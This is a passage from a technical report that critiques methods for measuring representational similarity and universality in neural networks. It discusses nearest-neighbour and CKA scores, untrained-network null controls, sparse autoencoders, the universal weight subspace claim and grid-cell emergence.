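The fall from 0.135 to 0.008 partly reflects a change in the test. Shi and colleagues point out that the ten nearest neighbours are much closer in a larger collection, so the same k compares the networks at a finer scale. Koepke and colleagues themselves found that the score stayed stable when k was fixed at 1% of the collection. Broad categories also cannot explain the score of 0.008 for 15 million pairs. Agreement on sixteen categories alone would give a score of about 0.00001, and reaching 0.008 would take about 12,000 categories. The two models therefore seem to agree on much more than broad categories, though far less than two copies of one representation would.

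### Same neighbours, different distances

Gröger and colleagues also report that different networks place the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. Their evidence comes from a version of CKA that weights a pair of inputs at distance r by exp(−r²/2σ²), with σ = 0.1. After calibration, this version showed no similarity for most pairs of models.

This test may have been too narrow to find any. In the original protocol, all vectors have length one. Koepke and colleagues found that, in the vision model DINOv2, an image and its nearest neighbour in the 1,024-image set have an average cosine similarity of about 0.80. That gives a squared distance of r² = 0.4 and a weight of about two billionths. If the vectors in this test were scaled the same way, the score contained almost no information about the distances between neighbours.

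*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. It argues that comparing mKNN with CKA mixes up two differences, because mKNN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, the paper adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. This measure builds each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the least total length, and counts the links that the two trees share. On the same 204 pairs, this overlap also rose with model size after calibration, and its correlation with mKNN was 0.968.

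They then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two networks agree about its length. If the lengths are a and b, each divided by a typical distance in its own network, the weight is

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\ln a - \ln b|}{\tau}\right),$$

where τ now sets how strict the comparison is.

| τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | mKNN score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
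| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores have to fall as τ shrinks, as You and colleagues acknowledge. The first two rows are roughly what one would expect if the lengths typically differed by 10% to 20%. Most distances in a high-dimensional space are similar anyway, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. It is more informative that the scores rose less with model size as the comparison became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge in which inputs they relate, both locally and globally, but much less in the distances between them.

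The global half of that conclusion is doubtful. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. The trees of the two example networks share three of their five links: cat–dog, car–bus and apple–pear. The other two, which join the groups and so hold the global information, differ. Shi and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the shared links in the vision–language pairs they studied, so the tree overlap mostly repeats mKNN at k = 1. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but no trend with model size has been established.

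### When inputs come in order

Free shuffling assumes that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that any pairing would be equally likely if there were no real relationship. Gröger and colleagues warn that the assumption fails for grouped or clustered inputs. It also fails for recordings over time, where each moment resembles the next. Two smooth signals can match by chance over long stretches, and shuffling destroys the smoothness along with the pairing, so it sets the baseline too low.

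Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues faced this problem in *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which compared 14 models trained on electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity from the scalp, with each other and with vision and language models. The EEG data came from six people watching three hours of a television series. Instead of shuffling, the researchers slid one whole sequence of representations along the other and moved the end round to the start. This breaks the match between brain activity and programme but keeps both sequences smooth. For one family of EEG models, mKNN with a vision model rose with model size, but the baseline from these circular shifts rose about as fast. Free shuffling would not have shown this, because its baseline depends only on k and n.

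The EEG results do not fit the Aristotelian pattern well. Among EEG models from different families, both mKNN and CKA were higher for models that better predicted standard features of the recording. When EEG models were compared with language models, CKA still rose with this ability, but mKNN showed no consistent trend. This is the opposite of the result for images and captions. Waehner and colleagues suggest that low-level sensory features may determine which EEG moments are neighbours, but they did not test this. The finding is tentative because it comes from 14 models and one data set, but it suggests that "local but not global" may describe image–caption data rather than networks in general.

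### One reality or overlapping constraints

None of these scores can show why networks are similar. Bosch and colleagues' Umwelt Representation Hypothesis attributes similarity to overlapping constraints and predicts only partial alignment ("Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it). A network that recognises dog breeds and one that detects tumours use different features, but neither is a worse model of the world. If networks are more similar than chance but share only limited fine detail, that fits this hypothesis at least as well as the idea that they are converging on a single optimum and haven't reached it.

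There is also some evidence that the remaining differences are not pure noise. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, measured how much four vision models disagreed about each of the 1,024 Wikipedia images. Disagreement among three of them predicted how far the fourth would deviate from their consensus, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.43. Similarity to language models was also up to twice as high for images on which the vision models agreed as for other images. A similarity score therefore depends on the inputs as well as the two networks, and a researcher could double it by choosing the images. But some images may be ambiguous to any model, so these results do not decide between the two hypotheses.

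Even a perfect similarity score would not show that the networks represent reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance cannot determine what a representation is about, since networks could get the same scores by representing the world or something merely correlated with it. A more direct test would compare equally capable networks whose data or tasks differ in known ways. The Umwelt hypothesis should predict which inputs the networks will represent differently, while under the Platonic hypothesis these differences in representation should shrink as the networks improve.

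## Untrained networks as a control

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions. A brain scan consists of thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately without correcting for the number of tests. With 10,000 tests and a threshold of 0.001, about ten should pass by chance.

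An untrained network can serve as a control. It has the same architecture as the network under study, but its weights are random, so it cannot have learned anything. A researcher runs the whole analysis on it, and if the pattern still appears, training is not needed to explain it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, lists many methods that give plausible results on untrained networks. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier, and they can look just as convincing after researchers randomise the classifier's weights.

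### Sentiment in a random BERT

The paper's own example uses BERT, a language model from 2018, with random weights. It takes 300 sentences from film reviews, averages the activations over each sentence, and correlates every principal component at every layer with whether the review is positive. Some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05. As with the salmon, these low p-values come from running many tests, and a standard correction should remove them.

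A probe, a simple classifier trained on the random network's activations, also predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance. No correction removes this second result, because the activations do contain the information. A random network still gives each word its own vector, and the vectors for "wonderful" and "terrible" are nearly perpendicular, like any two random vectors in 768 dimensions. The average over a sentence keeps a trace of each word. The probe can use labelled sentences to find a direction that is positive for one word and negative for the other, so the learning happens in the probe rather than in the network.

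To separate what the network learned from what was already in its input, the paper proposes a test. A researcher picks a score, such as the accuracy of a probe, and computes it for the trained network and for B copies with fresh random weights. Each copy gets its own probe, trained from scratch. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as large as the observed one}}{B + 1}.$$

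If the trained network were no different from the B random ones, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. Including the trained network's score in the count also keeps the p-value from being zero. If three of 100 random networks score at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks.

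| Task | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, BERT | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Every layer is better | Only the middle layers are better |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160M | Even the embeddings are much better | The final layers are better |

BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result, since its advantage over the random networks grew towards the later layers. Most of BERT's layers do contain information about parts of speech, but much of that information is in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers.

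The geography test used a different null model, which kept the trained embeddings (the vectors for individual tokens) and randomised only the layers above them. This measures what the trained layers add to the embeddings, whereas randomising the embeddings too would have measured the effect of training as a whole. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and the output of the last random layer still explained 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better, and by the last layer the gap was about 25 standard deviations of the null scores. Pythia had therefore learned a good deal of geography, but most of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

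### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four failure modes that people often lump together as "fragility". Cases from earlier sections fit them too.

| Failure mode | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The finding depends on the sample, the seed or the number of tests | The salmon |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | One power law for a spectrum whose exponent drifts along the tail |
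| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Random typing and random growth as causes of Zipf's law |
| Mismatch between measure and claim | The score measures something other than what the claim is about | A probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes sentiment |

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and an untrained control is most useful against a mismatch between measure and claim. The control helps much less with the other two problems. According to the paper, non-identifiability is the deepest of the four, because more data or better error bars do not solve it.

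### Readable features without training

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. One version was the model before training. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, replacing the embeddings too in one version and keeping the trained embeddings in the other.

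They also made a version that should fail, which kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

To score the features, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 from each SAE and had another language model describe each one from passages in which it was active. They then gave the model new passages with some tokens marked, and it used the description to decide whether the marks were in the right places. They report the result as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

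For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the version with noisy embeddings stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower. This fits an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, in which the same kind of score separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

Dictionary size may explain some of this. The SAEs have 64 entries per dimension, or about 33,000 for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger dictionaries have room for a separate feature for every token. Heap and colleagues similarly suspect that features in larger SAEs are more specific and so easier to describe.

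The random networks produced single-token features. One feature from an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, running shoes or practice devices. Such a feature is easy to describe but involves no understanding of the word.

Heap and colleagues measured the difference with the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has zero entropy, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has three bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but generally stayed low in the randomised ones. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. The randomised models matched the trained ones on the score but had simpler features.

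A short calculation shows why an SAE works on a random network at all. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few dictionary entries, x = Dz, where most of the coefficients z are zero. If a layer multiplies x by any matrix W, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

A linear layer changes the dictionary but keeps the coefficients the same, so they stay just as sparse. Text is very sparse to begin with, since each position holds one token out of 50,000. Real layers are not purely linear, but Heap and colleagues found signs that random ones can also add sparsity. When they fed unstructured Gaussian noise through a small random network, an SAE could compress the output nearly as well as when the input had been sparse. They leave open whether preserving sparsity or adding it matters more in transformers.

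The result may not extend beyond language. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because useful concepts in board games, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse in the input the way a rare word is.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Two studies from May 2026 used untrained networks to test convergence and got opposite results. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average linear CKA between pairs of models was 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for randomly initialised versions of the same models. The overlap between nearest neighbours (k = 5) was also higher without training (0.592 against 0.435). Usama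 and Chang conclude that training drives models apart from a common starting point set by their architecture.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) used 22,248 photographs of objects to study 162 vision models, of which 161 were trained and one was untrained. For each model, they computed a table of similarities between every pair of photographs and broke it into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight. A food dimension, for instance, gives high weights to pictures of food. They looked for the closest counterpart of each dimension in every other model, and calibrated the match by shuffling the photographs.

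The universality scores ran from almost zero to 0.54, while repeated analyses of the same model agreed with a median score of 0.84. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks all scored near zero, which suggests that training creates the shared structure. People who looked at the top photographs for each dimension saw no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Most of the universal dimensions grouped photographs by the kind of object in them.

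The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Usama and Chang compare untrained models with each other. Mahner and colleagues measure universality against a set made up almost entirely of trained models, so a low score means that a network lacks the dimensions that trained models share. Untrained networks can have a lot in common with one another and still share very little with trained ones.

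Three sentences show how:

- A: "The bank raised its rates."
- B: "The bank raised its flood wall."
- C: "Lenders now charge more for loans."

An untrained transformer spreads its attention almost evenly, so its representation of a text is close to an average of random token vectors. The dot product of two different random vectors is near 0, and that of a vector of length one with itself is 1. The dot product of two such averages is therefore roughly

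$$\frac{\text{number of matching word pairs}}{\text{words in the first text} \times \text{words in the second}}.$$

For A and B this is 4/30, or 0.13, and for A and C it is zero. Every untrained transformer will place A near B, whatever its random weights, because the distances in all of them depend on the overlap in words. Trained models should place A nearer to C, though they may differ on the details. The untrained models then agree with each other more than the trained models do, even though only the trained models share a structure that reflects meaning.

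This probably explains much of the 0.864. If so, Usama and Chang go too far when they call the similarity left after training a residue of shared architecture and data statistics rather than convergence on a common model of reality. The similarity could have fallen from 0.864 to 0.612 because training replaced one shared structure with another. Comparing each trained model with untrained versions of the others would help decide. If the remaining similarity is a residue, those scores should be high too.

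The measure also matters, because Usama and Chang use linear CKA without calibration. For two unrelated networks with d = 4,096 units each, a common width among their models, and n = 800 inputs, the chance formula d/(n + d) gives 0.84. The actual baseline is lower, but it may differ before and after training. The overlap in neighbours is more convincing, since chance alone would give only about 0.006.

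CKA between trained models also varies a great deal with depth. It was 0.944 in the middle layers, 0.875 up to the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 after that layer. Trained models therefore score below 0.864 on some layers and above it on others, so the comparison is fair only if both figures cover the same layers.

The score was 0.000 at the embedding layer. Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' different vocabularies, and infer that the similarity in later layers comes from learning. But their untrained models became similar too. A simpler explanation for the zero score is that they take activations at the last token, and prompts to chat models usually end in the same marker. Every problem would then have the same embedding, and subtracting the mean would leave nothing to compare.

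The untrained models could also help explain another finding. Trained models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true in mathematics. Usama and Chang attribute this to more diffuse attention on hard problems. If untrained models showed the same gap, the gap would have to come from the wording of the problems or the mix of subjects.

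### Choosing a null

An untrained network is one of several possible null models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists most of those below and recommends that researchers report which one they used, since each is used to answer a different question. Training on altered data is not on that paper's list and is added here.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
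| Random weights throughout | Architecture and inputs | Did training create the pattern? |
| One block re-initialised | All other trained weights | Does the pattern depend on what this block learned? |
| Random rotation of the activations | All distances and angles | Does the pattern depend on individual units? |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | Could the probe have fitted any labels this well? |
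| Early checkpoint | Architecture, data and some training | When does the pattern appear? |
| Training on altered data | Architecture and training method | Does the pattern come from a particular property of the data? |

A poorly chosen null can make the test meaningless. For example, rotating the activations doesn't change CKA, nearest neighbours or the eigenvalue spectrum, so every null score equals the observed one and the p-value is 1 whether or not the structure is real. Rotation is the right null for a claim about individual units, such as that one unit detects curves.

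Re-initialising one block has a different weakness. The blocks after it receive inputs unlike those in training, which can disrupt their processing and remove a pattern from later layers even if the pattern didn't depend on what the re-initialised block had learned. The result is easier to interpret if the pattern survives.

Weights can also be randomised in more than one way. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model than its initial weights did. They suspect this is because the size of the weights changes during training. Tamai and colleagues found that weight size alone can change how a random network behaves. Running both kinds of randomisation shows whether a difference requires learned weights or only larger ones.

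Most of these nulls take little compute. Rotating activations, shuffling labels or re-initialising a block takes at most one extra run through the data, and Pythia's developers have published its weights from before training. Altering the training data takes much more compute because a network must be trained again, but it is the most informative test of where a pattern comes from. Mahner and colleagues report a small example with four vision models that differ only in their training images. The model trained only on faces had a universality score of 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored between 0.102 and 0.106. The test photographs showed objects, which put the face model at a disadvantage, but the comparison still shows that the training images matter, which an untrained network could not have shown.

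### What a match or a win means

A pattern that also appears in an untrained network can still be real, but it is no evidence about what networks learn, because learning did not create it. It can come from the architecture or the inputs, which the untrained network shares with the trained one. For example, every untrained transformer reflects the overlap in words between two sentences. Such a pattern may even be universal in the sense that it appears in every network of a class. A researcher may also be able to find it in the inputs without any network.

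Trained and random networks may also score alike because the score is too coarse. Heap and colleagues deliberately trained poor SAEs, with only two dictionary entries per dimension and four active at a time. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the normal SAEs did, but their descriptions scored about as well. A score that barely changes when the SAEs are this much worse could easily miss the difference between a trained network and a random one. For this reason, they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

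An untrained network is easy to beat, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. Training changes almost everything about a network, including the size of its weights and how evenly its activity is spread. Untrained networks of the same design also tend to get very similar scores, so a small improvement can be many standard deviations above their mean, as in the geography test. A low p-value shows that training changed the score, but the change may have little to do with the claimed structure.

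An untrained control can show that training produces the heavy tails that Martin and Mahoney found in weight spectra, for example, but not that those tails are power laws. The long tail of a large trained layer is easy to distinguish from the spectrum of random weights, yet most of the power laws that Thamm and colleagues tested failed.

A stricter control for a claim about a specific structure is a network trained equally well on data without that structure. For the circle that month names form in a language model, the control would be a second model trained on text with the month names shuffled. This model would have weights of realistic size and would learn grammar normally. If its month names did not form a circle, the general effects of training could not explain the circle in the original model.

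## Repeating a finding in independently trained networks

A control can establish that training produced a pattern in one network. Testing whether other networks have the pattern requires more networks, trained independently of one another. Public repositories hold thousands of models, but many are fine-tunes, which are copies of a trained network (the base) that someone has trained a little further for a particular purpose. Two fine-tunes of one base share its random starting weights, its original training data and most of what it learned.

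Suppose a researcher measures something in n fine-tunes of one base, and the shared base gives any two of the measurements a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as precise as an average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

independent networks. If ρ is 0.5, 500 fine-tunes are worth about two independent networks, and so are 5,000. Ten networks with separate starts and no correlation are worth ten.

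### The weight-subspace hypothesis

In December 2025, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues reported in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* that networks "systematically converge to shared spectral subspaces regardless of initialization, task, or domain". A subspace is a flat region with fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a sheet of paper in a room. They claim that, within one architecture, each layer's weights lie close to the same small subspace in every trained model, so a few numbers per layer would be enough to tell the models apart.

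The first version covered more than 1,100 models, including 500 vision transformers (image models with the architecture used in language models), 50 versions of the language model LLaMA-3-8B, and 500 LoRAs for another language model, Mistral-7B. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns a small correction, so the layer uses

$$W + BA,$$

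where A has only r rows and B only r columns. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the correction has about 131,000 adjustable numbers, while W has 16.8 million. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), A typically starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so the correction is zero at first.

Kaushik and colleagues look for the shared subspace with principal component analysis, one layer at a time. For the Mistral adapters it works like this:

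1. Take the matrix A for one layer from all 500 adapters. Each has 16 rows, which gives 8,000 vectors.
2. Subtract their mean and find the directions in which they vary most.
3. Keep the leading directions and discard the rest. Do the same for B.
4. Rebuild an adapter using only the kept directions, and test how well the model still works.

Most of the variance was in 16 or fewer directions. For nine tasks, adapters were rebuilt from a subspace estimated from 450 other adapters. The originals scored 73.7 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, and the rebuilt ones scored 72.3. When the subspace was estimated from 50 adapters, the rebuilt ones scored only 55.8. This is odd if all adapters share 16 directions, because 50 adapters supply 800 vectors, which should have been enough to find those directions.

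### How many starting points

The number of files is much larger than the number of independent networks.

| Collection | Models | Independent starts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B adapters | 500 | 1 |
| Vision transformers | about 500 | Mostly 1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 50 | 1 |
| GPT-2 | 177 | Mostly 1 |
| Flan-T5 | 8 | 1 |
| ResNet-50, first set | 5 | Some |
| ResNet-50, second set | 9 | 9 |
| StyleGAN2 image generators | 20 | Most |
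| 3D-shape generators | 20 | 20 |

The project page by Kaushik and colleagues describes the vision transformers as having "random initializations", but the paper lists them as fine-tunes of a single Google model. Many also seem to come from the same few experiments, with names that differ only in learning rate or dropout. The GPT-2 collection is even more lopsided, with about two thirds coming from one user's project on estimating the effort software tasks require. It also includes the original GPT-2 converted to other file formats. Broido and Clauset had a similar problem with fungal networks.

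When lukeplato (2025) posted the paper on Hacker News, a commenter called modeless objected that the subspaces seemed universal only among models fine-tuned from the same pretrained base. The commenter asked whether it was surprising that such models were extremely similar.

The objection is clearly right about the full weights. The average of 500 fine-tunes of one base is close to the base itself, so a model rebuilt from that average plus 16 directions starts with nearly all of the base's capabilities. On vision transformers left out of the collection, the rebuilt models were 87.8% accurate and the originals 91.3%. We can't interpret this result without knowing the accuracy of the average alone. The control that Kaushik and colleagues emphasise is to rebuild the Mistral adapters from leftover directions, which works far worse. But those directions were left over because they hold less of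 the variance, so they would do worse in almost any collection of models.

The corrections that fine-tuning adds to a model's weights need not be alike. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with six different objectives. Three of them changed the weights in almost exactly the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.97. A fourth, direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer better answers to worse ones, moved the weights into an orthogonal subspace. Finding that 500 adapters for different tasks had corrections in common would therefore be a real result.

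A shared random start can make separately trained weights look alike. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B separately for classification and summarisation. The two LoRA A matrices were very similar when they started from the same random numbers, largely because of that shared start rather than shared knowledge. The B matrices depended much less on the seed.

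A shared initialization could explain the number 16. If all 500 Mistral adapters started from the same random A, their rows would cluster around the same 16 initial rows, which span at most 16 dimensions. The analysis would find a subspace of about that size even before training. Anyone with the training code can easily check whether the adapters shared an initial A. The similarity of the B matrices needs another explanation, since B starts at zero. It may be that all of them were trained to correct the same base model.

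Kaushik and colleagues also point out that the split into A and B is not unique. For any invertible matrix R, the pair BR and R<sup>−1</sup>A gives the same correction. Their analysis therefore describes the matrices as stored. They suggest analysing the product BA instead, which would be a better test, particularly with adapters that start from different random numbers.

*Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, makes a much narrower claim. It assumes only that, for similar tasks and modalities, adapters "of a pretrained model" share a subspace. This is enough for practical uses such as storing hundreds of fine-tunes of one base model in much less memory, whether or not a second base model would have the same subspace.

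### What the networks trained from scratch add

The October 2026 revision partly answers the objection by adding networks that do not share a base. The most important are nine ResNet-50 image classifiers, trained from random weights on data ranging from medical scans to house numbers. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt five of them, each time using a subspace estimated from the other eight. When they kept 80% of the variance, average accuracy fell only from 81.0% to 77.9%.

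What this means depends on how they divided the weights. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over the image. Kaushik and colleagues treated each kernel as a separate vector, so a 3 × 3 kernel has nine dimensions, and nine directions can reproduce any such kernel exactly. Many of the kernels in a ResNet-50 are 1 × 1, a single number each, and one direction reproduces those exactly. By my count of the standard architecture, 36 of the 52 layers in the analysis use 1 × 1 kernels, and they hold about half of the weights.

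Independently trained classifiers build most of their 3 × 3 kernels from the same one or two spatial patterns. The paper reports that keeping 80% of the variance takes 2.10 million coefficients, and a ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million kernels of this size, so the average is under two directions per kernel. If the nine weights in each kernel were independent random numbers, it would take eight of the nine directions. Smoothness may be enough to explain the shared patterns. If neighbouring weights tend to be similar, the leading principal components will be a broad blob and then simple gradients, much as they are waves in any smooth data.

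This is also a far weaker claim than one about whole layers. The top-left corner of a kernel is the same position in every network, but the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. In the toy network from the start of this report, swapping the two units and adjusting the next layer to match would change the weights but not the network's behaviour. Two independently trained networks will almost never have corresponding units in the same order, so researchers have to match the units before comparing whole rows of weights. Models fine-tuned from the same base keep its unit order, so they need no matching.

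The 3D-shape generators are 20 small networks, each trained from scratch on one shape. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt them from a subspace that kept 95% of the variance and was computed with the network being rebuilt included. The rebuilt networks produced points that averaged 0.087 from the true shape, compared with 0.051 for the originals. Keeping that much of a network's variance should preserve much of its behaviour even if it has nothing in common with the other 19. It would be more informative to compare the number of directions needed with the number needed for 20 unrelated matrices of the same size.

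Kaushik and colleagues rate each collection with a "suitability score", based partly on the power-law exponents of its weights, and the networks trained from scratch score low. For this reason, they treat the ResNet result as something like a lower bound. This risks counting good reconstructions as evidence for the hypothesis while blaming poor ones on the sample. They acknowledge that controlled experiments to separate the individual factors remain future work. Their theorem about independently trained networks assumes that training selects the main directions of each layer's inputs, which nobody has proved for networks in general.

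The evidence so far supports shared weight subspaces among models fine-tuned from the same base model, and shared filter shapes among some convolutional networks. It does not support a common weight subspace among transformers trained from different initializations.

### Neurons and features across seeds

Changing only the random seed is the simplest way to get independent networks. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared language models that had the same design but five different seeds. For each neuron, they searched every other model for the neuron whose activity correlated with it most strongly over 100 million tokens.

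The best match among many thousands of neurons will correlate fairly well by chance, so the researchers subtracted a baseline, which was the best correlation after randomly rotating the other model's neurons. Only 1% to 5% of neurons counted as universal. These usually had a clear interpretation, such as responding to a particular word or to the position in the text.

This figure is low for networks that differ only in their seed, but it applies to single neurons. Two models could represent the same concept along directions that span multiple neurons, and this method would miss it. Sparse autoencoders should help because they identify directions rather than single neurons, but their training also depends on a random seed.

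In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much an SAE's features depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. They trained SAEs on the same activations of the same model, changing only the seed. In one case, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a counterpart in the other dictionary, so most features depended on the seed. Chance cannot explain the 30% that matched, because in 4,096 dimensions the best match for a random direction among 131,000 others has a cosine of only about 0.07.

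Agreement varies with the type of SAE and the scoring method. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that researchers should treat consistency as a goal, and report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features for one common type of SAE. But the average would also be 0.80 if 70% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.45, and then almost a third of the features would have no real counterpart.

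A study that reports how many features SAEs trained on different models share should also report how many features two SAEs trained on the same model share. Suppose SAEs trained on two different models have 25% of their features in common. If two SAEs trained on one model share 90%, the two models differ a lot, but if that figure is only 30%, the models may be nearly as alike as the method can detect.

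### From one model to all models

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. The standard view had been that most neurons mix unrelated concepts.

The estimate comes from one model, but the title refers to neural networks in general. A model has so many neurons that the estimate for that model can be quite precise, with a standard error of about one percentage point from a random sample of 1,000 neurons. But the standard error doesn't measure how much the share varies between models. The share might be 85% or 40% in the next model, and sampling more neurons from the first wouldn't reduce that uncertainty.

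If a researcher draws n independent networks at random from some class and all of them show a structure, the share p of the class that has it could still, with 95% confidence, be as low as

$$p = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Networks examined, all with the structure | Share of the class could be as low as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

Cammarata's claim could also hold in every model without any neuron being universal in the sense of Gurnee and colleagues. Nearly every neuron in each network might have a single job, but those jobs might differ between networks. To test whether the claim holds across models, researchers would have to repeat the estimate in models trained from other seeds and by other developers, using the same rules for what counts as one job.

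### Grid cells and researchers' choices

A pattern can appear in many independently trained networks because they all share a design choice that produces it. The best-studied case involves grid cells, brain cells that fire at regularly spaced places as a rat walks around a room, forming a hexagonal grid. In 2018 two groups (Cueva and Wei, and Banino and colleagues) reported that similar units emerge in artificial networks trained on path integration, the task of keeping track of position from a stream of speeds and directions. Sorscher and colleagues added a theory in 2019. Together the results suggested that grid cells are a natural solution to this task for both brains and machines.

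Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* by training thousands of networks with different architectures, settings and ways of encoding the target position. The networks almost always learned to track position but almost never developed grid cells unless the researchers had made particular choices.

The most important choice was how the training target represented the network's position. Grids appeared when the target was the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds most at one location, but not when it was a pair of coordinates. Even with place cells, grids appeared only if each cell's response was a bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition, a shape modellers can make by subtracting a wider bump from a narrower one.

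A short calculation shows why the ring matters. Any response can be written as a sum of waves. For a plain bump of width σ, the strongest wave is the flattest one, so no particular spacing stands out. Now subtract a second bump with the same total and twice the variance. The strength of the wave with wavenumber k becomes

$$e^{-\sigma^2 k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma^2 k^2}.$$

This is zero for the flattest wave and largest at k = √(2 ln 2)/σ, a wavelength of about 5.3σ. Three such waves at 60 degrees to each other form a hexagonal grid with a spacing of about 6.2σ. With a σ of 10 centimetres, the grid points would be 62 centimetres apart, and doubling σ would double the spacing. The modeller's choice of σ therefore largely determines the grid. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that real place cells do not have the required shape, and that the networks do not reproduce the several distinct grid spacings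 found in animals.

Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and Why Grid Cells Appear or Not in Trained Path Integrators* (2022) that grid cells emerge robustly when their theory predicts them and fail to emerge when it predicts they should not. On this view, a survey that includes many settings where the theory predicts no grid cells will find few. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues argued in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that this reply indirectly confirmed their point, because the theory's conditions have nothing to do with path integration. They also found the theory only "occasionally suggestive" of what trained networks do.

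Although their titles suggest more disagreement, both sides accept that grids appear under some conditions and not others. The reply is a good defence of the theory as an account of those conditions, but not of the broader claim that learning to navigate is enough to produce grid cells. The exact share of networks that developed grids is less meaningful, because it depends on how many unsuitable settings the survey included.

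### A sampling plan

To test how widely a finding holds, researchers should first fix the class of networks, the measurement and the score that counts as showing the structure. They should also decide which failed training runs to exclude, using a criterion other than the structure itself, such as accuracy on new data. Then they can change one factor at a time.

| Factor to vary | What to hold fixed | What a failure would mean |
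|---|---|---|
| Seed | Data, architecture and training method | The structure depends on chance |
| Data | Architecture, training method and set of seeds | It reflects something in the original data |
| Architecture | Data, training method and amount of training | It depends on the design |
| Training method | Data, architecture and starting weights | It depends on the objective or the optimiser |

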